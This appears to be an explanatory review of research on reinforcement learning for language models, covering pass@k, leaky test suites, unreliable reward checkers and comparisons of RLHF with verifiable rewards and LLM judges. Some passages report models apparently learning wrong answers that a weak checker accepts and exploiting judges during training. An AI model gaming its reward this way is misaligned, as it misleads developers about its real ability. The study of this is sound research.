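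The claim that longer training expands a model's range comes mainly from NVIDIA. In *Scaling Up RL*, the team trained a small model through at least eight successive runs, which took about 16,000 processor-hours. They used a small KL penalty and periodically reset its reference point to a recent copy of the model, which let the model change much more than a fixed reference would have allowed. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles, apparently in percentage points. However, pass@1 can rise a lot without the model solving any new problems.

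*BroRL* (2025) credits an earlier NVIDIA study, ProRL, with showing that prolonged training expands the range of problems a model can solve. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of training steps, and performance stagnated or even began to decline. BroRL addresses this by sampling many more answers to each problem. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, sampling 512 answers instead of 16 raises the chance of at least one success from 1.6% to 40%.

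*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can make real progress even while its pass@256 falls. Suppose a model solves a problem once in eight attempts during training. If its true success rate is one in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%. More training on the problem can't raise that figure, but it can make the model's solutions less varied, so that it fails on other problems. In the paper's experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised average pass@1 on two difficult tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

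They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so some of these "new" solutions may have been within the base model's range. Their second experiment is more convincing. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. The loss of range therefore results at least partly from how developers choose training problems.

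Smaller studies from 2026 mostly suggest that ordinary, short training runs help a model select answers it could already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The study attributes most of the improvement from short training to better formatting, and reports a modest gain in reasoning after sustained training. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and its trained version solved 19. The developers cancelled a longer run because of this result, though they acknowledge they never tested NVIDIA's recipe.

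The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning straight from a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model was first trained to imitate solutions to the same questions, the imitation raised pass@32 and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the outcome depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. Training mostly helps the model choose more reliably among solutions it already knows when it often succeeds, but may bring out new behaviour when the problem is just beyond its ability.

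### Where the gains come from in 20 released models

Pass@1 can also improve for a reason that has little to do with knowledge. Reasoning models write at length, and tests usually limit how many tokens they may use, so a model that stops thinking sooner will finish more of its answers and score higher, even if its reasoning is no better. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated this effect from the others by comparing 20 publicly released models with the reasoning models they started from.

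A model's score with one attempt per question is the share of answers it finishes multiplied by the share of finished answers that are right. Suppose a model starts out finishing 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 52% of those right, for a score of 46.8%. Finishing more often accounts for 15.6 points of the 16.8-point gain, and being right more often when it finishes accounts for only 1.2.

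Yang then separates a third component, called reach, for problems that only one of the two models can solve. Reach is the number of the trained model's successes on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's successes on problems where the trained model did the same. The subtraction is necessary because eight attempts can easily miss a solution. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about two cases out of three.

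When answers were limited to about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. Much of the trained models' advantage disappeared when the starting models had more tokens. Yang picked problems on which the trained models had done better at the 4,000-token limit, scoring 68% against the starting models' 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80% on the same problems.

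The next table gives average changes, in percentage points, when both models in each pair had the token limit used in training. The mathematics rows measure accuracy only on problems that both models finished.

| Test | How often the starting model finished | Gain from finishing | Gain from being right once finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Often ran out of tokens (4 models) | +7.8 | +0.2 |
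| Physics | At least 93% of the time (16 models) | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| Competition mathematics | Less than 90% of the time | +4.5 | +3.5 |
| Competition mathematics | At least 90% of the time | −1.1 | +8.1 |

In all 16 cases where the starting model already finished nearly every answer, more of the finished physics answers were right after training. Most of these models had seen little or no physics during reinforcement learning, so the improvement carried over from mathematics. It wasn't large, and some of it came from writing answers in a form the grading program accepted. When a language model regraded the answers more leniently, the gain shrank by about 8%.

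Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems, and averaged 0.3 points on the main physics set. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and found that only five were real additions. Yang tested 121 of them further. The starting model solved 87 when it had 56 more attempts. Another 22 no longer showed a difference between the two models when both answered again, and on nine the models' answers differed only in form. The remaining three were real additions, as were two of the 23 problems checked separately.

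The trained models seem to use steps that their starting models could already produce. On a random sample of problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts, a language model looked for the step that had made the difference. It identified 26 such steps, all of which also appeared in the starting model's answers. In 17 cases, the starting model had written the step in a failed attempt but had not carried it through. This looks much more like unreliable use of knowledge than a lack of it, and accurate rewards reduce that unreliability.

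The study has several limits. Eighteen of the 20 models have no more than 7 billion parameters, and most comparisons use eight attempts per problem. All the starting models had already learned to reason at length, mostly from stronger models, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add. The definition of reach also leaves out problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes failed to finish. These problems account for about a tenth of the gain in the 16 cases above and about a third in the others. Counting them as unsolved raises reach to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, the model with NVIDIA's prolonged training, but reach stays below 2 for the others measured. Two of the five real additions in physics also came from ProRL v2, so Yang's results don't rule out NVIDIA's claim.

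In a separate experiment, Yang trained a model with 8 billion parameters on physics. Repeated training on 60 hard problems raised its success rate on them from 10% to 28%, but had no effect on 293 other hard problems. Although the reward was accurate, the model learned little about problems on which it hadn't earned a reward. The feedback on easy questions discussed earlier has much the same limit.

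### When the checker is wrong

Published test suites for programs let through a lot of faulty code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks in which the test suites for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. These errors are systematic, because a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time.

Zhang tested the effect after preregistering the main predictions and criteria. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small programming model, on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps each. One copy was rewarded for passing a task's original tests, of which there are about three, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds, then scored both versions on 292 new tasks using the larger kind of test suite.

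The version trained on the larger suites did better by only 0.20 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The preregistered limit for a tolerable loss was 1.5 points. Both versions improved on the starting model by about two to three points on one set of new tasks and just under two on the other. The weak tests inflated training scores by 8.37 points relative to the other version, so a developer who watched only the reward would have overestimated the model's ability.

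Much of that extra reward went to programs with real bugs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite, and judged 47.6% of them to be genuinely wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the larger suite or the test set-up. The share judged wrong was 68.8% under the first version of the classification rules and fell as Zhang excluded more faulty tests, so it depends a good deal on how strict the rules are. For two other small models, the shares were 45.4% and 62.8%.

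The model didn't get worse despite the many rewarded bugs, probably because it never learned to seek them out. The share of false positives among rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already produced the same kinds of mistake. A quick audit before training predicted fairly well which tasks would reward wrong code. On the tasks it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

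This result is reassuring only for small models and short training runs. The experiment couldn't reliably detect a loss smaller than 1.5 points, and a more capable model might learn to exploit gaps that a small one finds only by accident. Zhang also didn't measure whether the wrong programs became harder for people to catch, as they did in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

A different kind of checker was much more harmful. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on two sets of problems. One set has mostly short numerical answers, and the other requires equations, matrices and similar objects, which can be written correctly in many ways. The table gives average percentage accuracy on eight tests. The model scored 13.3% before training.

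| Checker that supplied the reward | Trained on mostly numerical answers | Trained on complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for comparing answers | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Small model trained to compare answers | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of checker made little difference for numerical answers, but it determined whether training worked for complex ones. With the small comparison model as checker, accuracy fell below its starting level, dropping from 12.5% to 0.4% on one mathematics competition. This checker had agreed with human judgements in 83% of a set of difficult cases, but about one in six of the answers it accepted in that set was wrong. The trained model may therefore have learned to produce a type of wrong answer that the checker regularly accepted. The fixed rules tend to fail by rejecting right answers in an unfamiliar form,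 which wastes training but gives the model less to exploit.

All three checkers had access to the reference answer and only had to determine whether two expressions were equivalent. Even then, a reward described as "verifiable" can be a poor measure of correctness.

### Three kinds of reward for the same model

Aggarwal and colleagues also made one of the few direct comparisons between RLHF and its alternatives. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that its developer had already tuned heavily, on 3,000 mathematics problems, using a different source of reward for each copy. For RLHF, they used Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model trained on preferences. For verifiable rewards, they used a program that compares the final answer with a reference. The third source was a 32-billion-parameter language model that reasoned about each answer before scoring it.

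The table shows average accuracy in five mathematics competitions after training on problems whose answers a program can easily check, and after training on problems whose answers are hard to check this way. The last column gives accuracy on physics questions after the second kind of training. All scores are percentages.

| Reward | Needs reference answers | Easy-to-check training problems | Hard-to-check training problems | Physics |
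|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 35.2 | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| RLHF reward model | No | 37.3 | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| Rule-based checker | Yes | 39.6 | 35.7 | 16.0 |
| Language model as judge | No | 41.2 | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| Language model as judge, with the reference | Yes | 40.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 |

On the easy-to-check problems, verifiable rewards beat RLHF by about two points. On the hard-to-check problems, neither method improved the model much, while the judge raised its score by about eight points, even without reference answers. Each competition has only about 30 problems, so a difference of a point or two means little, but the eight-point gain is stronger evidence.

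The judge's advantage seems to come more from its ability than from the format of its feedback. Llama 3.1 8B, the base of the RLHF reward model, did no better as a judge (35.7%) than the reward model (36.0%). Qwen3-1.7B judging its own answers reached 38.8%, and an untrained 32-billion-parameter judge reached 41.9%. Extra training for the large judge on answers from the model it would judge raised the result to 43.4%. Training it on other models' answers produced slightly worse results than no extra training.

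That extra training complicates the claim that the judge needs no reference answers. The team trained it on about 19,000 judging examples, with right-or-wrong labels from GPT-OSS-120B, so it depended on a much larger model that could already recognise most of the right answers. The untrained judge is a better test of that claim, and it still beat RLHF by about six points. Access to reference answers made the judge considerably more accurate, but the models it trained scored about the same with or without them.

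"Hard to check" here means that a simple program can't tell whether the final answer matches the reference. An expert might still see at a glance that two equations are equivalent, and a strong model can work through the mathematics. A stranger's birthday is hard to check in a broader sense, because a judge couldn't work out when Adam Kalai was born by reasoning.

The comparison is also a limited test of human feedback, because no person judged any of these mathematics answers. Instead, a reward model trained on general preferences scored the competition solutions. The results show that an off-the-shelf reward model is a weak guide to mathematics, but not what RLHF would achieve with skilled raters who had enough time for each solution.

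On open-ended requests, where no reference answer exists, Qwen3-1.7B judging its own answers did about as well as RLHF or better in most comparisons. In one, it won 8.5% of contests against a reference model on difficult prompts, compared with 6.0% for the better of two RLHF versions. But other language models decided these contests, so the result could partly reflect preferences that language models share. The debate experiments described earlier also showed that a model can learn to exploit a judge if training goes on long enough.

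### Checkable and open-ended work in late 2026

By late 2026, the most impressive AI results were in areas where answers can be checked very reliably. An OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, according to computer scientist Lance Fortnow's "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026). In December, an OpenAI model also disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere" (December 2026). In both cases the main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step.

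Lean is a better checker than an answer key because nobody has to know the answer beforehand. It needs only an exact statement of what the proof should establish. When a problem can be stated this way, a developer can reward solutions accurately even if no human rater could judge them unaided. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what mathematicians intended.

Results on ordinary professional work were less impressive. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. All six models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on every task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking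 out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for developers who want to use models to judge open-ended answers.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on verifiable and open-ended tasks ("The missing quadrant in responses to AI", November 2026). The contrast fits the idea that models improve fastest where developers have an accurate reward. It doesn't establish that RLHF is to blame for the weaker performance on open-ended tasks, even though developers still depend most on judgements of quality there.

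These results can't support that conclusion, because none of them compares the same model with and without RLHF. Commercial models go through both kinds of training, and their developers also choose how much data and computing power to spend on each subject. The tasks themselves also differ, since a research report has no single right answer and much of the work is deciding what matters. RLHF might even be narrowing the gap. In Amazon's Rufus-Air, the RLHF stage improved creative writing and left mathematics scores almost unchanged.

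A checker also helps after training. A system that is trying to prove a theorem can make thousands of attempts, discard every one that Lean rejects and publish the one that passes, so its success depends on pass@k. Someone who asks for a research report has no such filter, so their chance of getting a correct one is much closer to pass@1. The same model could therefore look very good at proofs and unreliable at reports even if human feedback had no effect on either.
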